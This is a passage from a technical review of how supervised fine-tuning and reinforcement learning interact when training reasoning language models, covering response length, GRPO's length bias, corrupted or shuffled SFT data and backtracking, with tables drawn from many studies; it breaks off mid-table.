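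A model that starts RL with short responses can still learn to write longer ones. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) varied the share of SFT examples that contained full reasoning. When the share was small, the model mostly wrote short responses at first. GRPO then quickly raised both length and accuracy, and both kept rising after accuracy exceeded that of the best model fine-tuned entirely on full reasoning. The paper's hypothesis is that GRPO first "mines" the few long solutions in the SFT data and only later goes beyond them.

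Reinforcement learning can change length in this way when longer and shorter rollouts for the same prompt earn different rewards, or when the algorithm weights them differently.

### The reward and the generation limit

A reward for correct answers favours responses of whatever length is most often correct. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then trained both with PPO, giving a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Responses nevertheless grew until many hit the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell, at some points to nearly zero.

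The share of responses over the limit eventually levelled off below 100%. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the limit had begun to act as a length penalty, even though the reward didn't contain one.

They then made the reward depend directly on length. Among correct responses, shorter ones received a higher reward. Among wrong responses, longer ones received a smaller penalty, which encouraged the model to keep thinking when it was likely to be wrong. This stabilised both length and accuracy. When they instead gave longer correct responses a higher reward, length grew sharply.

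Longer responses didn't always contain more reasoning. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself, and it used the word "alternatively", a sign of trying another approach, less often. A penalty on repeated phrases reduced the problem. With the same number of training samples, a token limit of 8,000 gave better results than 4,000 or 16,000.

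### How GRPO averages over tokens

Because GRPO averages over each rollout's tokens first, each token of a rollout with |o_i| tokens, in a group of G rollouts, has the weight

$$\frac{A_i}{G\,|o_i|}$$

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identifies this as a length bias. It gives tokens in short correct responses a larger push, which favours brevity, and tokens in long wrong responses a smaller penalty, which favours length. Dr. GRPO removes this bias by dividing by a constant, such as the generation limit. It also leaves out the division by the standard deviation. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group.

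Suppose a group has two correct rollouts, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 4,000, and six wrong ones, three of each length. The last two columns give the weight per token in hundred-thousandths.

| Rollout | Number | Advantage | GRPO's averaging | DAPO's averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | +1.73 | +21.7 | +8.7 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 1 | +1.73 | +5.4 | +8.7 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 3 | −0.58 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
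| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | 3 | −0.58 | −1.8 | −2.9 |

The token that ends a response affects length most directly. In this group, GRPO raises the probability of stopping at 1,000 tokens with a weight of 21.7 from the one correct rollout and lowers it with 3 × 7.2 from the three wrong ones. These weights cancel, as do those for stopping at 4,000 tokens. The averaging therefore doesn't favor either length overall when correct and wrong rollouts are equally long.

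The bias matters when correctness and length are already related. If both correct rollouts had 1,000 tokens and all six wrong ones had 4,000, a token in a wrong rollout would have one-twelfth the weight of a token in a correct one under GRPO, compared with one-third under DAPO. GRPO would therefore penalize long wrong responses relatively weakly, so they could persist for longer.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) also finds that correct and wrong responses roughly balance within a GRPO step, which keeps the bias modest. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses. Clipping this way excludes many more tokens from the update and leaves correct responses dominant, so responses keep getting shorter.

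The balance also disappears if a developer trains on only correct or only wrong responses. According to *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), GRPO favours shorter outputs in the first case and longer ones in the second. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two simpler methods that repeatedly fine-tune a model on its own responses. The one that used both correct and wrong responses produced longer outputs than the one that used only correct ones. The paper warns against mistaking this increase in length for better reasoning.

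*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard problems increase reasoning length because most rollouts are wrong, and that length keeps growing until the model can solve most of the problems. The cancellation above suggests that a low success rate alone isn't enough to cause this growth. Correct and wrong rollouts would also have to differ in length, as they often do on hard problems.

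Experiments show that the choice of averaging can matter, but they don't show a consistently large effect. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model. Responses grew under both methods while the reward was rising, but only GRPO's responses kept growing after that rise slowed. Dr. GRPO also made wrong responses on the test sets much shorter without reducing accuracy. Because Dr. GRPO changes both divisions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

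*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) likewise found that, with GRPO's averaging, Qwen3-1.7B-Base's wrong responses were much longer than its correct ones. *R$^2$PO* (2026) found only a small change after 100 steps of GRPO, with the average wrong response growing from 281 to 295 tokens and the average correct response staying at 212. These averages come from only 100 grade-school mathematics problems and were measured early in training.

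The same bias may have contributed to the runaway length in the PPO experiments by Yeo and colleagues. PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, but *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that all five open-source implementations it examined did, including OpenRLHF, which Yeo and colleagues used.

### Easy and hard problems in DeReason

Hu and colleagues studied how to divide problems in mathematics, science and other academic subjects between the two stages. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems with either SFT or GRPO, SFT gave better results. They therefore used SFT to teach broad knowledge and saved the problems that need the most reasoning for GRPO.

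Their method has three steps:

1. Qwen3-4B-Instruct rates each problem from 1 (direct recall) to 5 (eight or more steps of reasoning).
2. Problems rated 1 to 3 go to SFT, with example responses from a model of the same size as the one in training.
3. Problems rated 4 or 5 go to GRPO, which starts from the resulting checkpoint.

The easier problems cover many subjects, but mathematics makes up about 78% of those rated 4 and 96% of those rated 5. The table gives the average score on four reasoning benchmarks for two training datasets.

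| Training | WebInstruct-Verified | Webscale-RL |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO only | 37.6 | 32.6 |
| SFT only | 41.8 | 37.7 |
| SFT, then SFT on hard problems | 41.4 | – |
| SFT, then GRPO on random problems | 42.9 | – |
| SFT on easier problems, then GRPO on hard ones | 43.8 | 39.6 |

Dividing the problems by difficulty gained 0.9 points over dividing them at random. The comparison with more SFT shows that the hard problems helped only when the model was trained on them with GRPO.

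Hu and colleagues also ran GRPO separately on problems of each difficulty rating, starting from both the base model and an SFT checkpoint. From the base model, responses at every rating began at about 1,200 tokens. Within 40 steps, their lengths differed by more than 1,000 tokens across ratings. Responses to the hardest problems stayed as long or grew, while those to the easiest fell below 500 tokens.

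When GRPO started from the SFT checkpoint, responses got shorter at every difficulty rating, and those to the hardest problems fell from about 4,200 tokens to 3,000. Harder problems still got longer responses throughout. The base model had to learn during GRPO to write more on harder problems. The fine-tuned model had already learned this, so GRPO mostly removed surplus text.

These lengths are grouped by problem difficulty, so they show that responses to harder problems were longer, not that successful responses were longer than failed ones. One passage in the paper describes the lengths as grouped by reward, but the reward was either 0 or 1, the groups run from 1 to 5, and the figure's caption refers to difficulty.

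GRPO's averaging might have contributed to the split, but a simpler explanation is that easy problems need less reasoning. The 8,192-token limit could also have led the fine-tuned model to shorten its longest responses.

Shorter responses didn't always come with better results. When GRPO started from the SFT checkpoint, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, gradually declined in the runs on problems rated 1, 2 or 3 and held up only in those on problems rated 4 or 5. The model may have cut useful reasoning, but training on problems that mostly require recall might also have been a poor match for the test.

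The base model's outputs were much more varied at the start, with an entropy of about 2.0. Its entropy fell steeply over the first 20 steps and then settled below 0.10. The fine-tuned model's entropy started at about 0.30, declined more slowly and ended higher than the base model's. Although the fine-tuned model started with low entropy, GRPO still shortened its responses to the hardest problems by more than a quarter.

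### A compact notation in ORION

ORION used SFT to make reasoning much shorter. GPT-4.1 wrote solutions to about 40,000 mathematics problems in a notation without ordinary language, where each step is an operation label followed by an expression. ORION then fine-tuned two 1.5-billion-parameter models on these solutions, both of which already reasoned at great length. One was a model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, and the other was DeepScaleR, which came from further reinforcement learning on the first.

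After SFT, the developers tried GRPO and their own method, SLPO, which adds a bonus of up to 0.1 for the shortest correct responses in a group. The table gives unweighted averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Stage | DeepSeek model, accuracy | Tokens | DeepScaleR, accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT on the notation | 37.5% | 5,794 | 48.7% | 4,678 |
| After SFT | 13.2% | 158 | 13.5% | 121 |
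| SFT, then GRPO (1,000-token limit) | 36.8% | 435 | 37.3% | 443 |
| SFT, then SLPO (2,000-token limit) | 32.3% | 468 | 43.0% | 850 |

SFT lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 24 points and DeepScaleR's by 35. The developers attribute the drop to the notation, which leads straight to an answer. The original models often used words such as "wait" to check and revise their work, but the SFT examples had no equivalent. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the lost accuracy while adding only a few hundred tokens to the reasoning.

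The recovery looks more complete than it probably was. The evaluation capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, and the original DeepSeek model averaged 7,481 tokens on AIME 2024. Many of its responses must have hit the limit, which would have lowered the score that the compact model had to match. DeepScaleR also lost its advantage over the DeepSeek model during SFT, and GRPO brought both to almost the same accuracy.

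The model kept its compact style only when the generation limit was short. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the old, wordy reasoning returned, and some runs collapsed. According to the developers, the model still occasionally produced long solutions, and rewarding the correct ones made long solutions more common. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, most long attempts would have been cut off before the answer and received no reward.

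After this training, the GRPO models still averaged only about 440 tokens when the evaluation allowed 8,000. Training under the limit had therefore made their responses compact even when they had room for long reasoning. For DeepScaleR, the limit may also have affected length more than the brevity bonus did. SLPO rewarded short responses but allowed 2,000 tokens, and its responses were about twice as long as GRPO's.

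Using SLPO alone to shorten DeepScaleR's reasoning, without SFT on the notation, was less stable. Responses first shrank by nearly half, but after about 300 steps they grew rapidly to the 8,000-token limit, and training failed.

### When models without SFT write less

SFT can also keep reasoning from becoming too short. *Advancing Adaptive Multi-Stage Video Anomaly Reasoning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about unusual events in videos. SFT on 1,755 annotated videos taught the model to describe the scene, explain what was abnormal and recommend a response, and to skip any of these that a question didn't need. The researchers then ran 1,000 steps of a modified GRPO on 6,448 other videos.

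The fine-tuned model's responses stayed long and stable in length. Without SFT, the same reinforcement learning led to much shorter responses and a lower reward. In contrast, R1-Zero's responses grew steadily without SFT, and the base model's responses in the DeReason runs on hard problems held their length or grew.

The video model's reward helps explain the difference. One component compared the reasoning steps in a response with those the question called for. The fine-tuned model already wrote these steps in the right format and could earn this reward by continuing to do so. A model without SFT had to learn the format from the prompt and its own attempts. So the longer responses are partly due to a reward that favoured the structure learned in SFT.

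| Training | Multiple-choice accuracy | Grade for sound reasoning, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.8% | 0.762 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 94.0% | 0.781 |
| SFT only | 95.8% | 0.874 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 96.4% | 0.876 |

Reinforcement learning without SFT produced short responses but still raised multiple-choice accuracy by 4.2 points. It improved the quality of the written reasoning, as graded by another language model, much less. Most of the improvement on both measures came from SFT. Adding reinforcement learning after SFT raised multiple-choice accuracy by 0.6 points, or about eight of 1,314 questions.

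### Long and short traces before reinforcement learning

Longer SFT examples often lead to better results after reinforcement learning, though not simply because they are longer. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on correct solutions to the same MATH problems, using either long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview or short ones from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. With enough data, the long solutions raised accuracy on the 500-problem MATH-500 test set above 70%, while the short ones levelled off below 55%.

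Reinforcement learning added more than 3 points to models fine-tuned on long solutions and almost nothing to those fine-tuned on short ones. These runs used a reward that depended on length, which may have suited the long-solution models better. The two sources of solutions also differ in style, because QwQ's solutions include checks and alternative approaches.

A second experiment separated length from the source of the reasoning. Yeo and colleagues built long solutions by prompting ordinary models to clarify a problem, break it down, solve a step and reflect on it. They compared them with QwQ's long solutions. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent before and after reinforcement learning.

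| SFT solutions | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from prompted steps | 48.2 → 52.4 | 2.9 → 2.7 | 21.0 → 21.0 | 18.1 → 19.2 |
| Written by QwQ | 54.1 → 59.4 | 3.5 → 4.0 | 21.8 → 25.2 | 32.0 → 34.6 |

Both models improved on MATH-500, the test closest to their training problems. On TheoremQA and MMLU-Pro, reinforcement learning helped the model trained on QwQ's solutions more than it helped the other model. The benefit of long examples evidently carries over to other tests only if the examples contain useful ways of reasoning.

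*Through the Valley* (2025) provides further evidence that long solutions help for reasons other than their length. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 8,000 or 128,000 long solutions. SFT initially made the models less accurate. During reinforcement learning, their responses quickly became shorter while their accuracy rose above its original level. Models without this SFT wrote slightly longer responses and improved only a little. The long examples had taught the small models something useful, even though much of the extra text was unnecessary.

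Kang and colleagues compared SFT on the shortest, longest and randomly chosen examples from the same datasets. Training on the shortest examples raised accuracy fastest during SFT. After GRPO, however, the Llama-3-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B models trained on the shortest examples had clearly lower average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks than those trained on random examples. The researchers suggest that short examples are closer to what the model already writes, which makes them easy to learn but poor preparation for harder reasoning.

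With Qwen3-4B-Base, by contrast, all the SFT datasets raised accuracy before GRPO, but most lowered final accuracy compared with GRPO alone. The exceptions were the longest examples and a mixture of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest, and the mixture gave the best final result. Short examples thus weren't harmful when combined with long ones, but training only on short examples lowered final accuracy.

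Short solutions tend to belong to easy problems, so selecting examples by length also partly selects them by difficulty. Kang and colleagues may therefore have partly measured the effect of difficulty. Yeo and colleagues largely avoided this by using the same problems for both lengths. DeReason's success with easier SFT problems suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Its SFT examples came from a model that wrote long responses, and the fine-tuned model still wrote thousands of tokens on the hardest problems.

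### When the supervised length persists

Average response length after SFT often changes during reinforcement learning, and after SFT on long solutions it can either rise or fall. Responses grew in the experiments by Yeo and colleagues but shrank in *Through the Valley*. These studies used different models, rewards and training settings, so comparing them doesn't show what determines the direction.

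A model can keep its pattern of reasoning even when the length changes. In DeReason, the fine-tuned model still wrote more on harder problems even as its responses became shorter overall. The video model kept its sequence of steps because the reward favoured those steps. A length or style from SFT seems most likely to persist when it still earns more reward than the alternatives.

A model's reasoning habits before SFT may also matter. ORION's models could return to long reasoning because they had practised it extensively, and SFT on the compact notation hadn't erased it. A model without that history might keep the notation even with a generous limit. ORION tried Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which hadn't learned R1's long reasoning, but that model's training failed during reinforcement learning and the paper left it out of the results.

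## Format and reasoning content: what reinforcement learning keeps

SFT examples teach a model both a format (the tags, the steps and the place for the answer) and particular reasoning, which may be right or wrong. If reinforcement learning needs only the format, developers can worry less about mistakes in their SFT data. Several groups have tested this by fine-tuning models on wrong reasoning.

### Injecting errors into GSM8K solutions

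Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) report the largest of these experiments in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They used OLMo-2-1B, a base model with about one billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They sorted the mistakes from a preliminary GRPO run into six types: wrong arithmetic, an invented number, the wrong operation, a number in the wrong place, an extra step and a missing step.

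A program then put these mistakes into GSM8K's solutions. It changed the first or last equation and recalculated everything that followed. In one solution, 6 × 2 = 12 students have brown eyes, so the class has 12 × 3/2 = 18 students. Replacing the 6 with an 8 changes the second calculation to 16 × 3/2 and the answer to 24.

The researchers varied the share of corrupted solutions from 10% to 100%, and whether the reasoning, the answer or both were wrong. Including the original data, this made 361 SFT datasets. After SFT on each one, they ran GRPO with eight rollouts per group for up to 40,000 steps. The table gives pass@2 on the 1,319 test problems.

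| SFT data | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original GSM8K solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| Every example corrupted, average | 13.80% | about 60% |
| Lowest score among corrupted sets | 0.04% | 58.88% |
| Eight correct sums | – | 60.93% |
| Eight wrong sums | – | 69.30% |
| No SFT | – | 35.00% |

At every level of corruption, the average after GRPO was within 0.5 points of the result with the original solutions. The worst single run was 1.83 points lower, a difference of about 24 questions, which is within sampling error.

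The recovery from 0.04% is surprising because GRPO can't learn from a problem the model never solves. But even at a success rate of 0.02% per response, about 64 of 40,000 groups would contain a correct rollout, and each success makes the next more likely. The datasets that paired correct reasoning with wrong answers lowered accuracy most on average, so the 0.04% checkpoint was probably trained on one of them. Such a model may already calculate the right result and only need to learn to copy it into the answer.

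Those datasets make up 120 of the 361, so about a third of the experiment tests wrong answers rather than wrong reasoning. The recovery was just as complete in the other two-thirds.

### Eight wrong sums

Misra and colleagues also replaced the word problems with simple additions, which they call form-only traces. The table shows one correct and one wrong example, without the tags and calculator notation.

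| Part | Correct example | Wrong example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is 26 + 760? | What is 655 + 115? |
| Reasoning | The sum of 26 and 760 is 786. | The sum of 655 and 115 is 26. |
| Answer | 786 | 26 |

Fine-tuning on eight wrong examples like this one, followed by GRPO, led to a score 8.6 points higher than fine-tuning on thousands of correct GSM8K solutions did. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly teaches form and that reinforcement learning produces the reasoning on its own.

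The comparison varies the amount of training as well as the content. With four epochs and a batch size of four, eight examples give the model only eight updates, compared with roughly 7,000 for the full dataset. Eight updates can teach a layout without damaging the model's arithmetic much. The researchers suggest that longer SFT on detailed solutions may have limited GRPO's exploration. Fine-tuning on eight ordinary GSM8K solutions would show whether the benefit comes from the simple content or from the shorter training.

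The exact scores also look noisy. Training on eight wrong sums led to a score 8.4 points higher than training on eight correct ones, and the false arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason. The general advantage of short SFT is more convincing. Misra and colleagues tried six dataset sizes, from 8 to 256 examples, once with correct sums and once with wrong ones. Eleven of these twelve runs finished with higher scores than all 361 GSM8K runs.

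A model trained with GRPO but without SFT scored 35.00% at pass@2 and 80.1% at pass@32, so it could solve most of the problems at least occasionally. Its output was poorly formatted, and the evaluation accepted only answers that followed a specific marker, so the pass@2 score may be low partly because some correct answers were in the wrong format.

This makes GSM8K a favourable test for the idea that format is enough, since the model needed little new mathematical knowledge. The experiment also covers only one small model, and the long GRPO run gave it plenty of time to recover from the damage. More of the damage might remain on a harder benchmark or after a shorter run.

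Misra and colleagues also report almost no correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after GRPO, with coefficients between −0.06 and 0.00. This is partly an artifact of the experiment, because scores after GRPO barely varied among the corrupted GSM8K runs, leaving little variation to predict. Other studies also find that accuracy after SFT predicts final accuracy poorly, but this correlation adds little to their evidence.

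### Wrong traces and shuffled traces

Fine-tuning on wrong reasoning also did little harm in the puzzle experiments that Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on each of eight tasks, collected its solutions to new puzzles, and separated the right ones from the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the original model on either the right or the wrong solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning.

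Sudoku had no correct solutions to use. In six of the other seven tasks, fine-tuning on correct solutions and fine-tuning on incorrect ones either both raised or both lowered final accuracy compared with reinforcement learning alone. On Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model finished at 37.5% and 40.5%.

The wrong solutions came from models that had already practised the task, so they probably contained sensible strategies that happened to fail. The two kinds of solution also led to different response lengths, even after reinforcement learning. On Countdown, the model that started from correct solutions ended up writing 625 tokens on average, compared with 221 for the one that started from wrong solutions. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't mean that reinforcement learning erased everything except the format.

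Cai and colleagues then corrupted their best SFT datasets in another way, shuffling them so that each question came with the reasoning and answer for a different question. Every response was still well formed, and its reasoning still made sense for its original puzzle. Yet in the Countdown run and in a run on Arc-1D, a task about transforming rows of coloured cells, the models gained almost no reward and stopped improving after about 60 to 80 updates.

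The supervised loss explains why shuffling is so harmful. If the response y in the training data is independent of the prompt x, the model minimises the loss by ignoring the prompt:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = p(y)$$

Here p(y) is how often response y occurs in the whole dataset. Such a model solves a new puzzle only if a response meant for another puzzle happens to fit. On Countdown that almost never happens, because the answer has to use the numbers in the prompt. Nearly all rollouts then earn the same reward, so there is almost no training signal.

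Misra and colleagues' corrupted solutions keep this link to the prompt. The solution that replaces a 6 with an 8 otherwise follows the problem, and even the wrong sum repeats both numbers from its question. A model trained on such examples still learns to use the problem in its answer, so some of its attempts can succeed.

The link to the prompt probably explains why the two results differ, but the experiments also differ in other ways. The shuffled runs stalled early, and Cai and colleagues don't report continuing them for close to 40,000 steps. Shuffling the GSM8K solutions and repeating Misra and colleagues' long GRPO runs would test this explanation more directly.

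### How much backtracking to teach

The kind of reasoning in an example can matter a great deal, although its correctness matters little. Cai and colleagues wrote programs to generate solutions with a chosen number of backtracks. Each backtrack is a wrong turn followed by an acknowledgement of the mistake and a return to the last good step, from which the solution continues. The table gives accuracy in per cent after SFT on these solutions and then reinforcement learning. "Medium" means two backtracks for Arc-1D and Countdown and five for Sudoku, and "high" means three and ten.

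| Task and model | None | One | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D, Qwen 3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Arc-1D, Qwen 7B | 94.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Arc-1D, Llama 3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown, Qwen 3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown, Qwen 7B | 38.6 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 31.4 |
| Countdown, Llama 3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku, Qwen 3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
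| Sudoku, Qwen 7B | 11.8 | 20.8 | 32.1 | 28.0 |
| Sudoku, Llama 3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

Zero backtracks worked best on Arc-1D, one on Countdown, and five or ten on Sudoku. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks call for more backtracking. The Countdown result is the most consistent, since one backtrack worked best with all three models and also with the newer Qwen3.5-2B.

The Sudoku results are less clear. The smaller Qwen model scored zero with one backtrack and with ten, but 28.9% with five, which looks more like some runs failing than a smooth effect of backtracking. Responses with several backtracks averaged more than 7,500 tokens, close to the highest rollout limit of 8,000, so truncation may have contributed.

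Fine-tuning on correct Countdown solutions without backtracking left the smaller Qwen model at 38.9%, below the 47.9% it reached by reinforcement learning without SFT. Those solutions go straight to the answer, so a model that imitates them learns to commit to its first attempt. The examples with one backtrack teach it what to do when that attempt fails.

Results on Arc-1D show that reinforcement learning can also depend on the content of the examples. The same model reached 90.1% after SFT on solutions without backtracking, but only 23.4% without SFT. Those solutions apply specific rules for changing the coloured cells, such as removing stray ones, and the model evidently didn't discover enough of these rules on its own. On Sudoku without SFT, the model learned the correct format during reinforcement learning but got stuck at a reward of 0.1, exactly the reward for correct formatting.

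In a small test on mathematics problems, one backtrack also did better than none, by 25.7% to 20.8%. However, a stronger model had rewritten the solutions to add the backtrack, so the rewriting itself could have helped.

### Useful habits in wrong answers

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether the form of reasoning is enough. After the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its work and backtrack, while Llama rarely did either.

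After fine-tuning on examples that contained such habits, Llama caught up with Qwen during reinforcement learning. Examples with the same habits worked equally well even when all their answers were wrong. Two controls kept the format but left out the habits. One left the reasoning empty, and the other filled it with placeholder tokens to match the length of the useful examples. With either control, Llama finished at only about 30% to 35%, roughly where it had finished without any SFT.

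This probably limits how far the GSM8K result generalizes. OLMo could already work through short word problems, so a layout was enough to get GRPO started. Countdown requires searching through many combinations, and Llama needed examples of how to do that.

The same distinction appears in work on search agents, models that look up information over several steps. In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) selected fine-tuning examples in which an agent checked information, judged its sources, adapted its searches and recovered from errors. After reinforcement learning, models fine-tuned on examples with all four behaviours but wrong final answers did about as well as models whose examples also had correct answers. Selecting examples for the behaviours also worked better than selecting them for correct answers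 alone.

Longer examples could explain part of that advantage. On web tasks, the examples selected for behaviours averaged 6.8 steps, while those selected for correct answers averaged 3.9. The models may have benefited from learning to search for longer as well as from the behaviours themselves.

### How reinforcement learning selects a pattern

In these experiments, reinforcement learning builds on approaches the model already uses at least occasionally. Chen, Li and Zou (2025) turn this idea into a theory in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*. In their simplified setting, the model first chooses a reasoning pattern r for the question q, then gives an answer that is correct with probability s(r). They assume that training changes how often the model chooses each pattern but not how often each pattern succeeds.

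With a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy is then

$$\pi^*(r \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid q)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s(r)}{\beta}\right)$$

where π_ref is the SFT model and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Reinforcement learning multiplies each pattern's original probability by a factor that grows with its success rate. With β = 0.001, a pattern that succeeds just one percentage point more often than another gets a factor about 22,000 times as large. Almost any starting mixture therefore leads to the most successful pattern in the end, provided the SFT model uses that pattern at all.

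The starting mixture still affects how long this takes. When there is no KL penalty and each pattern has its own adjustable score, the score changes at the rate

$$\pi(r \mid q)\,\big(s(r) - \text{Acc}\big)$$

where Acc is the model's current overall accuracy. A pattern gains only if it succeeds more often than the model does on average, and patterns the model already uses often change fastest. The table works through an invented example with two starting mixtures.

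| Pattern | Success rate | Share, weak start | Rate of change | Share, strong start | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 90% | 5% | +0.021 | 60% | +0.102 |
| Second best | 60% | 70% | +0.077 | 30% | −0.039 |
| Poor | 10% | 25% | −0.098 | 10% | −0.063 |

From the weak start, overall accuracy is 49%, so the second-best pattern is above average. Its score rises almost four times as fast as the best pattern's. From the strong start, overall accuracy is 73%, and only the best pattern gains.

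Chen and colleagues prove that in the second situation, the combined share of all the other patterns falls below any small value ε within a time proportional to 1/ε. Their guarantee for the first situation is much weaker, because their upper bound on training time may grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern becomes rarer. Training could therefore be very slow, though the bound doesn't prove that it must be. SFT can help by making the best pattern common enough to avoid the slow phase.

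Their experiments broadly support the theory. On number puzzles, long arithmetic and difficult mathematics problems, reinforcement learning shifted models toward patterns with higher success rates. In long arithmetic, models either converged quickly or struggled at first, depending on the SFT mixture. The success rate of each pattern stayed about the same in some tasks but not all. For most tasks, the researchers used another language model to define and label the patterns, so the categories may be imprecise.

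The theory fits the contrast between corrupted and shuffled data, because a model trained on corrupted solutions still has some approaches that occasionally succeed, while one trained on shuffled solutions has almost none. It fits less well when SFT has taught the model wrong arithmetic, because GRPO may then have to make the same steps more accurate, and the theory rules this out by assuming that success rates are fixed.

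### Teaching a pattern without human rationales

If the pattern matters more than the individual examples, developers may not need people to write thousands of worked solutions, or rationales. Pang and colleagues tested this on a financial task, deciding whether two numbers in company documents refer to the same fact. The solution always follows four steps: find each number, work out what it describes, match the names and dates, and compare.

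Eight professional annotators wrote rationales for 10,000 examples. Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on all or some of these, then ran reinforcement learning on 100,000 questions that had answers but no rationales. In another version, GPT-4.1 rewrote a quarter of 1,000 rationales to make them wrong while keeping their four steps. In a third, Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model, wrote the rationales from a description of the steps and two examples. The table gives F1 on annual reports.

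| Rationales used in SFT | F1 after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | 77.1 |
| 1,000 by people | 82.3 |
| 1,000 by people, a quarter made wrong | 82.6 |
| 10,000 by people | 83.2 |
| 1,000 copied from the large model's own reasoning | 79.4 |
| 1,000 by the large model, following the taught steps | 83.6 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on 10,000 rationales scored 10.3 points higher than the one trained on 1,000, but afterwards the gap was 0.9 points. Making a quarter of the rationales wrong lowered the score by about 2 points after SFT, but made no difference by the end of reinforcement learning.

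The rationales that followed the taught steps did as well as the human ones and scored 4.2 points higher than the large model's unguided reasoning. Part of that gap could come from length, since Pang and colleagues limited output to 1,024 tokens and unguided reasoning tends to be long. On a second task, sorting bank transactions into 62 categories, model-written rationales scored 87.9 and human ones 87.2.

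The trained models also seem to have kept the pattern. Pang and colleagues looked for words that would often have changed the final answer if the model had chosen differently. In the model trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, these words were often specific to the task, such as "different" and "annual". In the model trained with reinforcement learning alone, they were more often general connecting words such as "but" and "because".

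These results apply to tasks where one procedure works every time. Competition mathematics and programming need different approaches for different problems, so teaching a single pattern is unlikely to be enough. The corruption test was also mild, because three-quarters of the rationales were still correct.

### When the format is missing

Reinforcement learning can work poorly if the model hasn't learned the required format, especially when the model has to use tools. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on several tasks in sequence. For search, the model had to write each request in a structured form that software could read. When they applied reinforcement learning to search without SFT, the share of correctly formatted responses fell and more responses hit the length limit.

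So reinforcement learning made the model's formatting worse. A model that can't write a valid search request gets no information back, so it has few successes to learn from. But the same researchers skipped SFT for mathematics, and reinforcement learning raised the base model's accuracy on the 2026 AIME from 6.5% to 25.8%. The base model could already write out a solution, so it didn't need SFT to learn how to respond.

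SFT on an unsuitable format can also hinder reinforcement learning. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) describes a model that writes code to reproduce a chart, compares the result with the original, and corrects the code. Reinforcement learning taught the model to correct itself even without SFT, although its reasoning was short and abstract and its final score was about 1% lower than with the full SFT. But when SFT covered only single attempts, the same reinforcement learning did not teach the model to correct itself. *MM-ReCoder* attributes this to the model's weakness in multi-turn conversations, and a further round of SFT on such conversations fixed the problem.

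## How much supervised training to do before reinforcement learning

The best amount of SFT ranges from none to a few passes through the data, depending largely on how often the base model already solves the training problems. A model with too little SFT solves few problems during reinforcement learning, leaving few successes to reward. Too much SFT makes the model harder to improve with reinforcement learning, even while its test scores are still rising during SFT.

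### Skipping supervised fine-tuning

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained four vision-language models by reinforcement learning, with and without SFT first. The SFT data (about 50,000 reasoning traces) and the reinforcement learning data (30,000 problems) came from the same source. The table gives average accuracy (%) on four visual mathematics tests.

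| Base model | Before training | SFT only | GRPO only | SFT, then GRPO | DAPO only | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
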